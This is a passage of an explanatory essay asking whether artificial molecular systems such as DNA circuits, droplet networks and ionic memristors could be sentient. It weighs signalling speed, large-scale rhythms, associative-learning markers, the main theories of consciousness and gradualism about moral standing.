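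This explains why experience is unified better than it explains why experience exists at all. The surface of a pond also combines the effects of wind, rain and a passing duck into one pattern, but nobody thinks the pond feels anything. Godfrey-Smith can reply that a pond has no point of view, which he thinks animals get from sensing, acting and the processing that links the two. An artificial system would also need a point of view.

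The three features that Brunet and Halina looked for in molecular machines are much easier to achieve than the 2023 requirements. Even a drop of detergent enzymes has them, and so would each half of the drop if it were divided. The 2023 requirements concern the organisation of the whole system. Some parts must signal to particular other parts, and the activity of the whole must form patterns that affect what the parts do. In 2016 Godfrey-Smith had already described interactions between neurons as "fast, targeted, and directional", but he had not yet given large-scale patterns a central role.

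In 2023 Godfrey-Smith thought people might well be able to build an artificial system that met these requirements. But the introduction to his later article describes him as arguing that the oscillations probably can't be reproduced in artificial hardware.

Large-scale electrical patterns can't be enough for sentience by themselves. A wave of voltage crosses the heart at every beat. In 2015 Gürol Süel's group reported that colonies of bacteria send waves of potassium ions from cell to cell, which change the voltage across each cell's membrane. Plant cells also affect one another electrically. Bacteria and plants lack neurons, which have long projections that carry a signal to a distant cell without affecting all the cells along the way.

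### The fruit-fly experiments

Some evidence that large-scale patterns matter comes from fruit flies, whose brains are about half a millimetre wide. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan recorded a fly's brain activity while they moved a shape through its visual field. The brain responded with a beta rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second and a slower wave. Reward affected the beta rhythm but not the slower wave. The beta rhythm was sensitive to the object's shape but not to how the object and its background were lit, while the slower wave was sensitive to the lighting but not the shape. In a sleep-like state, the beta response fell sharply but the slower one did not. The beta rhythm therefore seemed to accompany attention to an object.

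*Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features* (Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues, 2020) studied flies that could attend to either of two objects.

1. The researchers made each object flicker at its own rate. Flicker produces brain activity at the same rate, so it works as a tag. If one object flickers five times a second and the other seven, for example, strong activity at seven shows that the fly is attending to the second object.
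2. One object was larger than the other. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and without any intervention their brain activity followed the larger object's flicker more closely.
3. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, so that the fly associated reward with the smaller object.
4. When both objects were in view again, the fly was more likely to attend to the smaller one.

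The beta rhythm is faster than either flicker, but its timing became locked to the flicker of the object the fly was attending to. A project report published by the German research funder DFG adds that the rhythm increased during attention, and compares this to the role of beta rhythms in human attention.

The experiment separates attention from what reaches the eye, because the fly saw the same two objects before and after the training. But the researchers manipulated reward rather than the rhythm, so the rhythm might accompany attention without contributing to it. Disrupting the rhythm while leaving the targeted signals between neurons intact would be more informative. Attention also differs from experience, since people's attention can respond to images they don't consciously see.

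Godfrey-Smith also cites the apparent role of such rhythms in human vision, sleep and anaesthesia. He notes that they occur even in *Hydra*, a tiny relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. If so, an artificial system might not need a huge number of parts to have them.

### Flickering lights

Block has objected to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights and other modern devices constantly expose our brains to flicker at various frequencies. If large-scale rhythms matter a lot to consciousness, flicker that disturbs them should have obvious effects on experience, and it doesn't seem to. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

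Part of the answer may be that most everyday flicker is too fast. A lamp on a 50-hertz supply can brighten and dim 100 times a second, and most people stop seeing flicker at around 60. But people who close their eyes in front of a slower light, flashing about ten times a second, often see moving patterns and colours. This flicker changes both how individual neurons fire and the rhythms across the brain, so it doesn't show that the rhythms produce the patterns.

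### Electrical and chemical signals

Block thinks the conversion between electrical and chemical signals, which happens at synapses, may matter to consciousness. When a spike reaches the end of a neuron's fibre, the change in voltage lets in calcium ions, which make the neuron release a signalling chemical. The chemical crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres and binds to receptors on the next cell. The receptors let ions through, which changes that cell's voltage and may set off another spike.

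Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2026 interview that he cares about mechanisms, not the substance that carries them out. He thinks neurons might work with different ions from ours, though he stresses that he is not a chemist. An artificial molecular system could therefore have the mechanism he is interested in without being made of the same substances as a neuron.

Godfrey-Smith suspects that anything beyond a very simple nervous system would almost inevitably use both electrical and chemical signals, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A purely electrical system, with cells joined by pores, might be very fast but have trouble rewiring itself through experience, which chemical synapses do well.

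A purely chemical system has the opposite problem. The biologist Gáspár Jékely has described a "chemical brain" in which cells broadcast different signalling chemicals. Each cell responds only to the chemicals it has receptors for, so two cells can communicate without a fibre between them. If 50 kinds of cell each released a different chemical, each kind's receptors would determine which others could affect it, much as wiring would. Godfrey-Smith thinks such a brain could work well in some ways, but perhaps only if it were fairly simple and speed didn't matter much.

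DNA circuits resemble Jékely's chemical brain, with matching sequences in place of receptors. This lets them send targeted signals without wires, but they are slow.

If Godfrey-Smith is right about why brains use both kinds of signal, Block's mechanism makes a brain both fast and adaptable, which would be a good explanation for it that doesn't mention experience. Block could still be right, but, as Godfrey-Smith says, this leaves unexplained why the conversion should give rise to experience.

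### How fast a signal can travel

A molecule in still water typically takes t = L²/6D to diffuse a distance L, where D is the diffusion coefficient, about 10⁻⁹ square metres a second for a small molecule. Because the distance is squared, going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. A small molecule takes about 0.2 milliseconds to diffuse a micrometre, 3 minutes to diffuse a millimetre and 4.6 hours to diffuse a centimetre. A short strand of DNA takes roughly ten times longer.

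A nerve fibre is faster because no molecule has to travel along it. When a spike passes, ions cross the membrane at each point, and the change in voltage opens channels a little further along. Changing the voltage by 100 millivolts takes only about 6,000 ions per square micrometre of membrane. The spike moves at about 1 metre a second in a thin fibre and up to about 100 metres a second in the fastest ones. Neurons use diffusion to send signals across synapses, but crossing the 20-nanometre gap takes less than a tenth of a microsecond.

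| How the signal travels | Time to cover 1 centimetre |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of a small molecule | 4.6 hours |
| Chemical wave at 4 millimetres a minute | 2.5 minutes |
| Water flowing at 1 millimetre a second | 10 seconds |
| Thin nerve fibre | 10 milliseconds |
| Fastest nerve fibres | 0.1 milliseconds |

These times limit the size of a system that depends on diffusion. One cycle of a beta rhythm at 25 hertz lasts 40 milliseconds, during which a small molecule diffuses about 15 micrometres. A system that used only diffusion could synchronize such a rhythm across a large cell, but not across a fly's brain, which a molecule would take about 40 seconds to cross.

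A system 15 micrometres across could still have many parts. At a concentration of 100 nanomolar, it would contain about 100,000 copies of each kind of molecule. But in systems this small, reaction time is a bigger obstacle than distance. At that concentration, a DNA strand with a seven-letter toehold takes about 5 seconds to react, more than 100 times as long as a beta cycle.

### Whether a slow system could have experiences

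If everything in a person's brain, body and surroundings happened 1,000 times more slowly, each beta cycle would last 40 seconds, but every process would keep the same timing relative to the others. It is hard to see why this would stop the person from feeling anything. If only the brain slowed down, the person would miss most of what happened and couldn't catch a ball, but it wouldn't follow that they felt nothing.

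Godfrey-Smith's remarks on timing don't imply that experience requires a minimum speed either. He says that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer in one system than in another, the experience differs slightly too. This implies that a slow system's experience would differ from ours, perhaps greatly, but not that the system would have none. Block agreed with Carroll that conscious experience is intrinsically temporal, but a slow process also takes place in time.

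Slow signals matter more when they take longer to cross a system than the system's activity lasts. A typical DNA experiment uses a fifth of a millilitre of liquid, which would fill a cube about 6 millimetres wide. A strand would take about 16 hours to drift from one side to the other, but the network that distinguished 6s from 7s finished in about eight hours. Most strands on one side therefore had no chance to influence those on the other before the calculation was over. The tube glowed evenly because the chemists had mixed the ingredients evenly, not because its parts had coordinated their activity.

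### Who the subject would be

If a DNA circuit in a test tube felt something, it would be hard to say what was having the experience. The tube contains billions or trillions of copies of each part, with no fixed arrangement. The subject might be the whole tube or each copy of the circuit.

Counting copies of a circuit only works if each copy is a separate object. A DNA origami device has its own set of parts attached to one platform, so a tube of them contains as many circuits as platforms. In a free-floating network, any input strand can react with any matching gate, and the strand that gate releases can drift off and react with another gate, so no particular set of molecules forms one copy of the circuit.

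Treating the whole tube as the subject has a different problem. If someone poured half of the liquid into another tube, both halves would still give the same answer, because pouring removes nothing that a well-mixed circuit needs. One subject would apparently become two, then one again when the halves were poured back together. Cutting a brain in half, by contrast, destroys connections that the two halves can't replace.

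The liquid is also not very unified over short times, because a small molecule drifts only about 80 micrometres in one second. A fifth of a millilitre contains roughly 400,000 cubes of that width, and most of them can't affect one another within a second. Stirring would spread the signals faster, but it would also scatter the contents of each region, so no region would keep its own history.

Bekkers and Ciaunica, and to some extent Godfrey-Smith, link being a subject to maintaining one's own boundary, but the contents of a test tube are bounded only by manufactured glass. *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* compares the molecular networks inside single cells to long-range connections in the brain, because both can broadcast a state widely. It treats the cell membrane as where the cell exchanges molecules, energy and electrical signals with its surroundings.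 On this more permissive view, a single cell could be a subject, and perhaps an artificial compartment could too, but the argument doesn't support extending this to an open solution.

We can't count subjects by boundaries alone, because an animal contains many bounded cells. Godfrey-Smith asks what it means for an animal to be a collection of cells when free-living cells are minimal subjects. Each of a person's billions of neurons has a membrane and a metabolism, yet we usually count the person as one subject. Fast signals between the neurons are an obvious reason for treating the brain as one system. An artificial system would likewise need compartments that keep their parts together and signals that join the compartments.

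### Compartments, droplets, flow and waves

Chemists can speed up a circuit by fixing its parts close together. In 2017 Georg Seelig's group at the University of Washington, working with Microsoft researchers, attached DNA logic gates to an origami platform so that each gate reacted mainly with its neighbours. This cut the computing time from hours to minutes. It also gave each circuit a fixed structure, which makes it easier to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins.

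Compartments can do the same on a larger scale. In 2019 Tom de Greef's group in Eindhoven and its collaborators put DNA gates inside tiny capsules with protein walls. The gates stayed inside, but short DNA strands could pass through the walls and carry signals between capsules. The strands still travelled by diffusion.

Flow can carry chemicals much further. Water moving through a tube at 25 centimetres a second would cover a centimetre in one beta cycle. In a tube a tenth of a millimetre wide, this takes less than a tenth of an atmosphere of pressure. But the flow carries a signal only downstream, and giving each connection its own channel would take a great many tubes and valves. Blood has a similar limitation, since it delivers the same hormones to most of the body.

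A chemical wave can travel without a pump because its reaction produces more of the substance that starts it, which then spreads into fresh liquid and starts the reaction there. The wave's speed is roughly 2√(kD), where k is the rate at which the substance multiplies and D is its diffusion coefficient. If k is 1 per second, a wave of small molecules moves at about 4 millimetres a minute. This is within the usual range for the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture that produces moving bands of colour.

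The same formula shows why nerves are much faster. Voltage spreads along a thin nerve fibre as if its diffusion coefficient were about 25,000 times that of a small molecule, and open channels can make the voltage grow at a rate of several thousand per second. With these figures, the formula gives a speed of just under 1 metre a second. To match this speed by diffusion, a chemical wave would need a reaction that multiplies the substance at a rate of about 200 million per second.

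Chemists have used waves and oscillating reactions to compute. In 2020 Lee Cronin's group in Glasgow used a grid of 25 connected cells containing the Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture to recognise simple patterns. An electronic computer controlled the stirrers that made each cell oscillate, so much of the system's organisation came from outside the chemistry.

Linked droplets can carry electrical signals, as nerves do. In 2013 Hagan Bayley's group in Oxford printed networks of tens of thousands of water droplets in oil, each a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. A thin membrane like a cell's joined neighbouring droplets. The group put pore-forming proteins in some of these membranes so that electrical current flowed along a chosen path, although the pores didn't amplify the signal as nerve membranes do.

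Giovanni Zocchi's group in Los Angeles has made an "artificial axon" in which ion channels and ions produce real electrical spikes in water, without a living cell. It consists of an artificial membrane containing purified potassium channels, with an electronic circuit that partly replaces the other ion channels found in a nerve. In 2019 the group used two of these membranes to steer a toy car towards a light, but two are too few to form anything like a brain wave.

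### Ionic devices that imitate synapses

Other researchers have tried to reproduce the way a synapse changes with use, often with tiny channels full of salt water. The current through such a channel depends on the voltages previously applied to it, because earlier currents have moved ions around or attached them to the walls. Engineers call a device whose resistance depends on its history a memristor.

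In 2023 Lydéric Bocquet's group in Paris, with colleagues in Manchester, reported channels that retained a memory of earlier voltages for minutes to hours. They used the channels to imitate Hebbian learning, in which a connection becomes stronger when the cells it links are active together. In the same year Lanqun Mao's group in Beijing described a fluid-filled device that converted a chemical signal into an electrical one. This is one of the two conversions in the back-and-forth signalling that Block emphasises.

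In 2024 researchers in Utrecht and Seoul reported a device about 150 micrometres long that held a memory for around a second. How long the memory lasted depended on how long ions took to drift into or out of the device's channel. Since this time is proportional to the square of the channel's length, a channel a tenth as long should respond about 100 times faster. An ordinary computer read the device's output and did the final step in recognising simple patterns.

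Boya Radha's group in Manchester reported in 2025 that channels of this type could show four different kinds of memory, depending on the conditions. The same year, Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst described artificial neurons whose spikes closely matched those of biological neurons in voltage, energy and timing. Chemicals could alter how the artificial neurons fired, and one processed signals from living cells. These neurons are electronic devices, not droplets of salt water, so they reproduce some of a neuron's fine-grained behaviour but not all of its watery surroundings.

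Joining such devices has been harder than making them. In 2024 Aleksandra Radenovic's group in Lausanne connected two water-filled memristors to make a logic gate, a notable advance at the time. By Godfrey-Smith's count, a fly has about 200,000 neurons, each with many connections. Nobody has yet reported an artificial network in water with both targeted connections that learn and electrical rhythms that affect the whole network.

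It appears physically possible to join molecular signals into one fast system. Changing the voltage of a droplet 2 micrometres wide would take so little charge that one open pore, passing 10 trillionths of an amp, could change the voltage at an initial rate of about 80 millivolts per millisecond. If the droplet's other pores responded to voltage, one molecule's random movement could affect the whole droplet and, through its connections, neighbouring droplets.

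### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have proposed a different test for artificial systems. In a talk about their work, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, they accept that brains compute but argue that they do so differently from digital computers, a view they call biological computationalism. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026) gives three properties of this kind of computation.

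- It is hybrid, which means that it combines discrete events with continuous change. A neuron's spike is a discrete event, but continuously varying voltages and chemical concentrations affect when it occurs, and the spike changes them in turn.
- It is inseparable across scales. No level of the brain works independently of the levels above and below it.
- It is metabolically grounded. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and this limit affects how it is organised and what it can represent.

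Milinkovic thinks energy scarcity leads to the other two properties. Keeping separate levels would take too much energy, so the brain reuses the same processes at several scales. Some neurons also save energy by sending signals through smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. These voltages can carry more information per second than spikes.

Milinkovic and his colleagues offer some evidence that scale matters. They measured how strongly large-scale patterns of brain activity depended on activity at smaller scales. The dependence was higher in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, though ketamine didn't simply reduce it. It was also lower than in wakefulness during both deep sleep and REM sleep, even though people often have vivid dreams in REM sleep. The measure therefore seems to follow wakefulness more closely than it follows experience.

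The three properties also occur outside brains. A beating heart combines continuous voltages with discrete beats, its ion channels and large-scale waves affect one another, and it depends on a constant supply of energy. The subtitle of *Biological computation*, an earlier account of a similar idea, mentions hearts and flytraps. This doesn't refute Milinkovic and Aru, who say that their conditions are at best necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. They add that a subject needs a boundary and some coordination throughout.

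#### How molecular systems compare

DNA circuits are hybrid only in a weak sense, because in a tube with trillions of copies of each strand, no single reaction noticeably changes the concentration. A small droplet with a few voltage-sensitive pores would be a better example, because each opening would change the voltage, which would change the chance of further openings.

Most DNA circuits fail the condition about scale because their designers can separate the algorithm from the chemistry. The water-filled memristors do somewhat better. They store memory in the positions of ions in the channel, so changing the channel's shape or the salt changes how the device computes. But if engineers used thousands of them as standard components in a digital circuit, the algorithm could again be separated from the physical details of the device.

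All molecular systems need fuel to keep their reactions going. Milinkovic and Aru have a stronger requirement, that the limit on energy helps determine how the system computes. Cherry's proposal for choosing a winner, in which DNA strands compete for a shared supply and steadily break down, would come closer to meeting this than existing circuits do, because the winning strand would be the one that made the best use of a limited resource.

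A system could meet all three conditions without a living cell. Milinkovic and Aru describe suitable hardware as "possibly fluidic", and Research in Estonia makes clear that their view allows new materials. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they also think such devices would need structured randomness and a memory that depends on their physical history. Droplet networks and ionic channels fit this description much better than a DNA circuit that produces one output and stops.

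#### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept most of what Milinkovic and Aru say about the brain but deny that it matters to consciousness. The blog SelfAwarePatterns answers the point about continuous signals much as Chalmers did, by appealing to noise. It also points out that engineers separate software from hardware mainly to make computers easier to understand and maintain. A running program is a physical arrangement of the hardware, so in that sense a computer's algorithm is never separate from its substrate.

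The point about software is not very convincing, because Milinkovic and Aru don't deny that a running program is physical. They claim that in a computer, unlike a brain, the program's steps can proceed the same way regardless of the smaller physical details. The blog's better question, taken from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, is why consciousness should need this special organisation when other bodily functions, such as controlling movement, don't seem to. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that a simulated process may perform a similar function to a biological one, so a physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

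Block's discussion with Carroll helps explain why the two sides struggle to settle this. Block says a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason, but a machine can carry out computations that describe freezing without freezing anything. He thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

If sentience is like reasoning, which a computer can do by simulating it, a digital model of a droplet network could feel whatever the network felt, and building the network in water would have no special advantage. But the model might predict every change in voltage and feel nothing if sentience is like freezing, which a simulation can describe but not produce. The real network would at least have ions moving across its membranes, though it would still need the right mechanisms to feel anything.

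## What could count as evidence of sentience in a molecular system

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly. Scientists can only infer it from behaviour or from brain activity that accompanies people's reports of what they feel, as Rouleau and Levin (2023) point out in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. Even if chemists built a droplet network with targeted connections and electrical rhythms, they would still have to decide what could count as evidence that it felt something.

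### How researchers infer sentience in animals

In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses under the skin with dilute acetic acid. They later avoided the chamber where this had happened. When she gave the injected octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in a different chamber, they came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses that had not received the acid did not show this preference. A simple reflex would not produce this pattern, so many researchers treat it as a marker of pain, an observable feature that makes sentience more likely. Other markers are anatomical, such as nerve cells that respond to damage and brain regions that combine signals from those cells with other information.

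Markers are most convincing in animals closely related to us. A rat and a person inherited similar pain nerves from a common ancestor, so if both nurse an injured foot, the same kind of inner state probably explains both. Dror and colleagues note that such inferences become much less certain when an animal's brain shares few structures with ours. Octopuses are a harder case than rats because our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago, but they still have neurons and protect their bodies from injury.

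Seeking out a painkiller is a good marker of sentience in animals, but it is weaker evidence in a molecular system, which shares neither our ancestry nor our anatomy. Lidocaine blocks the sodium channels that carry nerve signals, and octopuses have channels similar to ours, so it is reasonable to think that the drug relieves them as it relieves us. A DNA circuit has no sodium channels. Chemists could give it a damage signal and design it to seek out a substance that turns the signal off, but their design would then explain this behavior without any need to suppose that the circuit felt relief.

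Doing a task well does not guarantee experience, even in humans. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) describes experiments showing that much of our sensing can happen without being felt. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can point to objects that they say they cannot see. Researchers learn this by asking them, which they cannot do with a molecular system such as a droplet.

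Rouleau and Levin want scientists to apply the same behavioural standards to every system, whatever its origin or composition. They are right that being made of DNA should not rule a system out in advance. The octopus experiment is good evidence because simpler explanations don't account for the results. Applying the same standards to a molecular system also means looking just as hard for simpler explanations of its behaviour, which are often easy to find.

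### Unlimited associative learning

Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated when they received food, and after a signal had repeatedly come just before the food, they salivated at the signal alone. This is associative learning, and very simple animals can do it. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that a more open-ended form, unlimited associative learning, could serve as a marker of consciousness in very different animals. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) list five features of it in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*.

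- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a round yellow flower with a sweet smell.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that had no significance for the animal before.
- **Second-order conditioning.** If a bell predicts food and a light predicts the bell, the animal can learn to respond to the light.
- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can learn even if there is a gap between the end of the signal and the food.
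- **Flexible value.** If the food starts to make the animal ill, it soon stops responding to signals that predict the food.

The learning is called "unlimited" because no animal lives long enough to form every association it could. Thirty features that can each be present or absent make about a billion combinations (2³⁰), so an animal that learned one every second would need 34 years to learn them all.

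Birch and colleagues argue that an organism could not learn like this without eight other capacities, which they call hallmarks of consciousness. It would have to make information widely available within itself, bind features into objects, attend selectively, represent the world and its own body, connect events over time, evaluate them, act, and distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events. They think there is enough agreement among researchers that a living organism with all eight would be conscious, even if some are unnecessary. Ginsburg and Jablonka had earlier made a stronger claim. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), they listed seven attributes and called them individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

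The marker is evidence of consciousness when present, but an animal that fails the tests might still be conscious. Birch and his co-authors declined to add a negative marker in *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to critics. The same limit applies to tests of a molecular system.

Direct evidence that trace conditioning goes with experience has to come from humans, because only humans can report what they experienced. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire trained people to blink at a tone that predicted a puff of air to the eye. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink whether or not they had noticed that one predicted the other. When there was a short gap between the two, as in trace conditioning, only those who had noticed the connection learned. This links trace conditioning to awareness that the tone predicts the puff. The participants who failed to learn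 presumably still heard the tone and felt the puff, so a creature could lack that awareness and still be sentient.

The evidence in animals is incomplete too. By 2020, researchers had found the separate abilities in rats, pigeons and goldfish, but Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test for the combination, second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

### Associative learning in chemical systems

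A very simple chemical system can imitate the learning of Pavlov's dogs. Let molecule F stand for food and molecule B for the bell. F always produces a response, but B produces it only with a memory molecule, M, which forms only when F and B are present together. Before training there is no M, so B produces no response. After F and B have been present together, some M remains, and B alone produces the response. In 2012 Simon McGregor and colleagues used simulated evolution to search for chemical networks that could learn an association, and the simplest one they found had a single core reaction.

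In 2019, Olli Ikkala's group in Finland reported a real material with this kind of memory, a water-based gel containing gold particles and a light-sensitive acid. At first, heat melted the gel but light alone did not. After the group applied heat and light together, the gold particles clumped and absorbed more of the light. Light alone could then melt the gel, though nobody supposes that the gel expected to be heated.

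*Programming a Pavlovian-like conditioning circuit in Escherichia coli*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, describes a genetic circuit that gives bacteria a conditioned response. The circuit works inside living cells, so it is not an artificial molecular system in the sense used here.

Chemists have proposed several DNA systems for associative learning. One design uses five strand displacement reactions and two reactions that break molecules down, and it can gain or lose a response depending on its past inputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Biological Associative Memory Learning Control System Based on DNA Strand Displacement*, describe a larger design with several inputs and a separate system for forgetting. *An Account of Models of Molecular Circuits for Associative Learning* (2022) describes mathematical models of gene circuits in which repeated training strengthens an association and other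 conditions can break it.

Other work comes closer to learning about compound stimuli. A simulated "chemical neuron" can have any number of input channels and learns which inputs arrive most often or close together in time. The DNA network that Cherry and Qian built in 2025 learns to recognise patterns of many pixels. But both systems mainly add up separate contributions from their inputs, and some patterns are impossible to learn this way. For example, when two smells each predict food alone but predict no food together, honeybees can learn to respond to either smell but not to both at once. Adding up contributions can't produce this behaviour, because if each smell alone contributes enough to cause a response, the two together contribute even more.

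| System | Built or modelled | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned gel | Built | All five features, because it can learn only one association, fixed by its design |
| Conditioned *E. coli* | Built, in living cells | All five, for the same reason |
| DNA conditioning circuits | Designed | Most of the five, though some designs can lose an association |
| Simulated chemical neuron | Modelled | Second-order conditioning and flexible value, with only limited learning about compounds |
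| DNA network that learns digits | Built | Second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and flexible value, with only limited learning about compounds |

In trace conditioning, a gap separates the end of the bell from the arrival of the food. People seem to learn the connection only when they notice it, but this is one of the easier features to produce with chemistry. If the bell molecule has a half-life of 10 minutes, a quarter of it remains 20 minutes after the bell stops, and food that arrives then can still produce the memory molecule. Chemists have also built DNA circuits that use memory strands to record which of two inputs came first, although these circuits do not learn. A feature that is good evidence of awareness in a person can therefore be very weak evidence in a test tube, where slow decay is enough to produce it.

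Second-order conditioning is harder to combine with flexible value. In the simple scheme, pairing a light with the bell does nothing, because a memory of the light forms only when food is present. A chemist could fix this by letting memories form whenever the response occurs, with or without food. But then the bell would strengthen its own association every time it produced the response, and the system would never learn that the food had stopped coming. To learn that, it would need to detect when expected food is missing. Jablonka (2017) includes such error signals in the architecture that unlimited associative learning requires, along with a dedicated memory and a way to give any compound input a positive or negative value. No system in the table has all of these.

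Most DNA circuits also run only once. *Supervised learning in an adaptive DNA strand* proposes buffered gates, which draw on a reserve of inactive molecules to keep working longer. A system that can rewrite its associations must at least be able to run more than once.

### Three theories applied to one imagined system

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 water droplets in oil has membranes between neighbouring droplets. Some droplets respond to light or chemicals, some store memories in pores that change with use, and some make the cluster swim. The cluster learns to swim away from a blue light that comes before a damaging chemical. The main theories of consciousness differ on which facts about the cluster would be evidence that it is sentient.

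According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition and the system, whatever it is made of, broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, evaluation and the control of action. To apply the theory to the cluster, researchers would need to trace the signal from the blue light. If the signal went straight to the swimming droplets, the theory would give no reason to call the cluster conscious. If it competed with other signals, and the winner reached the droplets for memory, evaluation and movement, the cluster would have at least a small workspace.

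It is unclear how small a workspace can be. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Minimal Instantiation, because tiny systems that most people consider nonconscious seem to meet the criteria of many theories. For example, in the DNA network that distinguishes 6s from 7s, two totals compete, and the winning strand spreads through the whole tube. A defender of the theory can reply that only a dye receives the result, but the theory doesn't specify how many receivers would be enough or what they would have to do.

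Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on physical causal structure. The theory identifies consciousness with Φ, which roughly measures how much the causes and effects within a whole system exceed those within its separate parts. For example, two switches form an integrated pair if each copies the other's state, but not if each keeps its own. To apply the theory to the cluster, researchers would have to know how each droplet's state affects every other droplet. If signals passed only forward, from the sensing droplets to the swimming ones, the cluster as a whole would have a Φ of zero, however well it learned to avoid the light.

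Nobody could calculate Φ exactly for such a system, because the calculation has to compare too many ways of dividing it. Even 100 droplets can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and the calculation has to compare at least that many divisions. The theory also attributes consciousness only to the part of a system where Φ is greatest. If a single droplet had a higher Φ than the cluster, the droplet would be conscious but not the cluster.

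On this theory, hardware affects whether a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel explains that a standard computer does most of its integration inside small separate components, so it would have only small pockets of consciousness whatever program it ran. A wet cluster could therefore be conscious while a computer that simulated it was not. Thermal noise, however, usually lowers Φ at the level of individual molecules, because it makes each one's next state depend less on the others, so the role of hardware doesn't support the idea that noise is important to sentience.

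A fine-grained functionalist would want to know how the droplets work in detail. In Godfrey-Smith's version, it would matter whether the cluster sensed and acted from a point of view, and whether its electrical rhythms spread across it and affected individual droplets. It might also matter how the pores changed with use and how closely the timing resembled a brain's. The theory provides no way to score a system and no agreed list of necessary details, so it would more readily support a comparison, such as "more like a brain than a chip is", than a verdict on whether the cluster is sentient.

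| Theory | Facts it needs about the cluster | Would a digital simulation get the same verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Which signals compete, and where the winner goes | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | How each part physically affects the others | Probably not |
| Fine-grained functionalism | Timing, rhythms, change through use and other details | Probably not |

The theories could also conflict over the wet cluster. Schwitzgebel recommends cautiously treating a system with features that many theories associate with sentience as a likelier case than a system with none of them. That would make the imagined cluster a much likelier case than any DNA circuit chemists have built. It would not give the cluster a high probability of sentience, because researchers developed most of these theories by studying humans and other animals. Schwitzgebel also argues that applying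 them to something so different is a very large extrapolation.

### Whether a designed marker is evidence

An observation is evidence of sentience only if it is more likely in sentient systems than in others. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient, and a marker appears in 90 per cent of sentient systems of its type and 10 per cent of non-sentient ones. Finding the marker raises the chance to about 9 in 1,000. But if chemists keep changing the system until it shows the marker, and would succeed whether or not it was sentient, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

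Birch and colleagues propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness in living organisms, where evolution had to produce the learning and its underlying mechanisms together. A designer may be able to produce the learning without those mechanisms. Birch and colleagues allow that people might design a non-living system that is capable of unlimited associative learning but lacks the hallmarks of consciousness. They compare it to a computer virus, which has open-ended heredity but is not alive and would not exist unless living things had designed it.

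Designed markers still have some value as evidence. If there were no shortcut, a chemist who built unlimited associative learning would have had to build the mechanisms too. Examining how the system works could show whether there was a shortcut. Birch and colleagues predict that the five features depend on overlapping mechanisms in animals, so brain damage that impairs one should partly impair others. Chemists could test for the same overlap in a molecular system by removing one component at a time. If trace conditioning depended on one slow-decaying molecule and everything else worked without it, the designers would have used a shortcut to produce that feature.

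Features that nobody designed would be better evidence. Chemists might train the droplet cluster only to avoid a blue light. If it then also learned about signals that predicted the light, weighed danger against food and stopped avoiding the light when the danger had passed, the training would not directly explain these additional behaviours. The chemists would still have to check whether some simple feature of the chemistry explained them.

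Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, who proposed the marker, are more hopeful about some artificial systems. Their paper *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* argues that a machine capable of this learning would need an ultimate value, such as its own persistence, and might have to be made of soft materials that respond to many conditions. Droplets and gels are soft, but no DNA circuit yet has anything like an ultimate value, because a circuit's activity does nothing to keep the circuit in existence.

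### Degrees of sentience and moral standing

The rule that all and only sentient beings count morally is simplest to apply if sentience is either present or absent. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways sentience could instead come in degrees. On weak gradualism, a sharp line separates no experience from minimal experience, and experience varies in richness beyond that line. On strong gradualism, which he thinks more likely, even the change from no experience to some experience is gradual.

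Some philosophers find strong gradualism incoherent. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen compare having a subjective point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't, rather than to being healthy, which comes in degrees. Godfrey-Smith answers with the example of life. Viruses have some but not all of the capacities that make up life, and biologists no longer expect a yes-or-no answer about whether they are alive. He suspects that phrases such as "the lights are on" make experience seem more all-or-nothing than it is.

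Gradualism does not imply that everything is slightly sentient. Godfrey-Smith notes that height comes in degrees, but this does not make more people tall. On his view, sentience arises from a cluster of features, so a DNA circuit could have one of them, such as memory, without having any experience. On integrated information theory, by contrast, even a tiny amount of Φ in the right place comes with a tiny amount of experience. The difference matters morally because a being with faint experience might have a faint moral claim, while memory alone seems to give a being none.

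Under weak gradualism, the moral rule still works. Any system past the line for sentience counts morally, and the richness of its experience affects how it counts. Under strong gradualism, there may be no fact about whether a borderline system is sentient, so the rule gives no definite answer. Godfrey-Smith ends his 2023 talk by asking what happens to moral consideration in that case.

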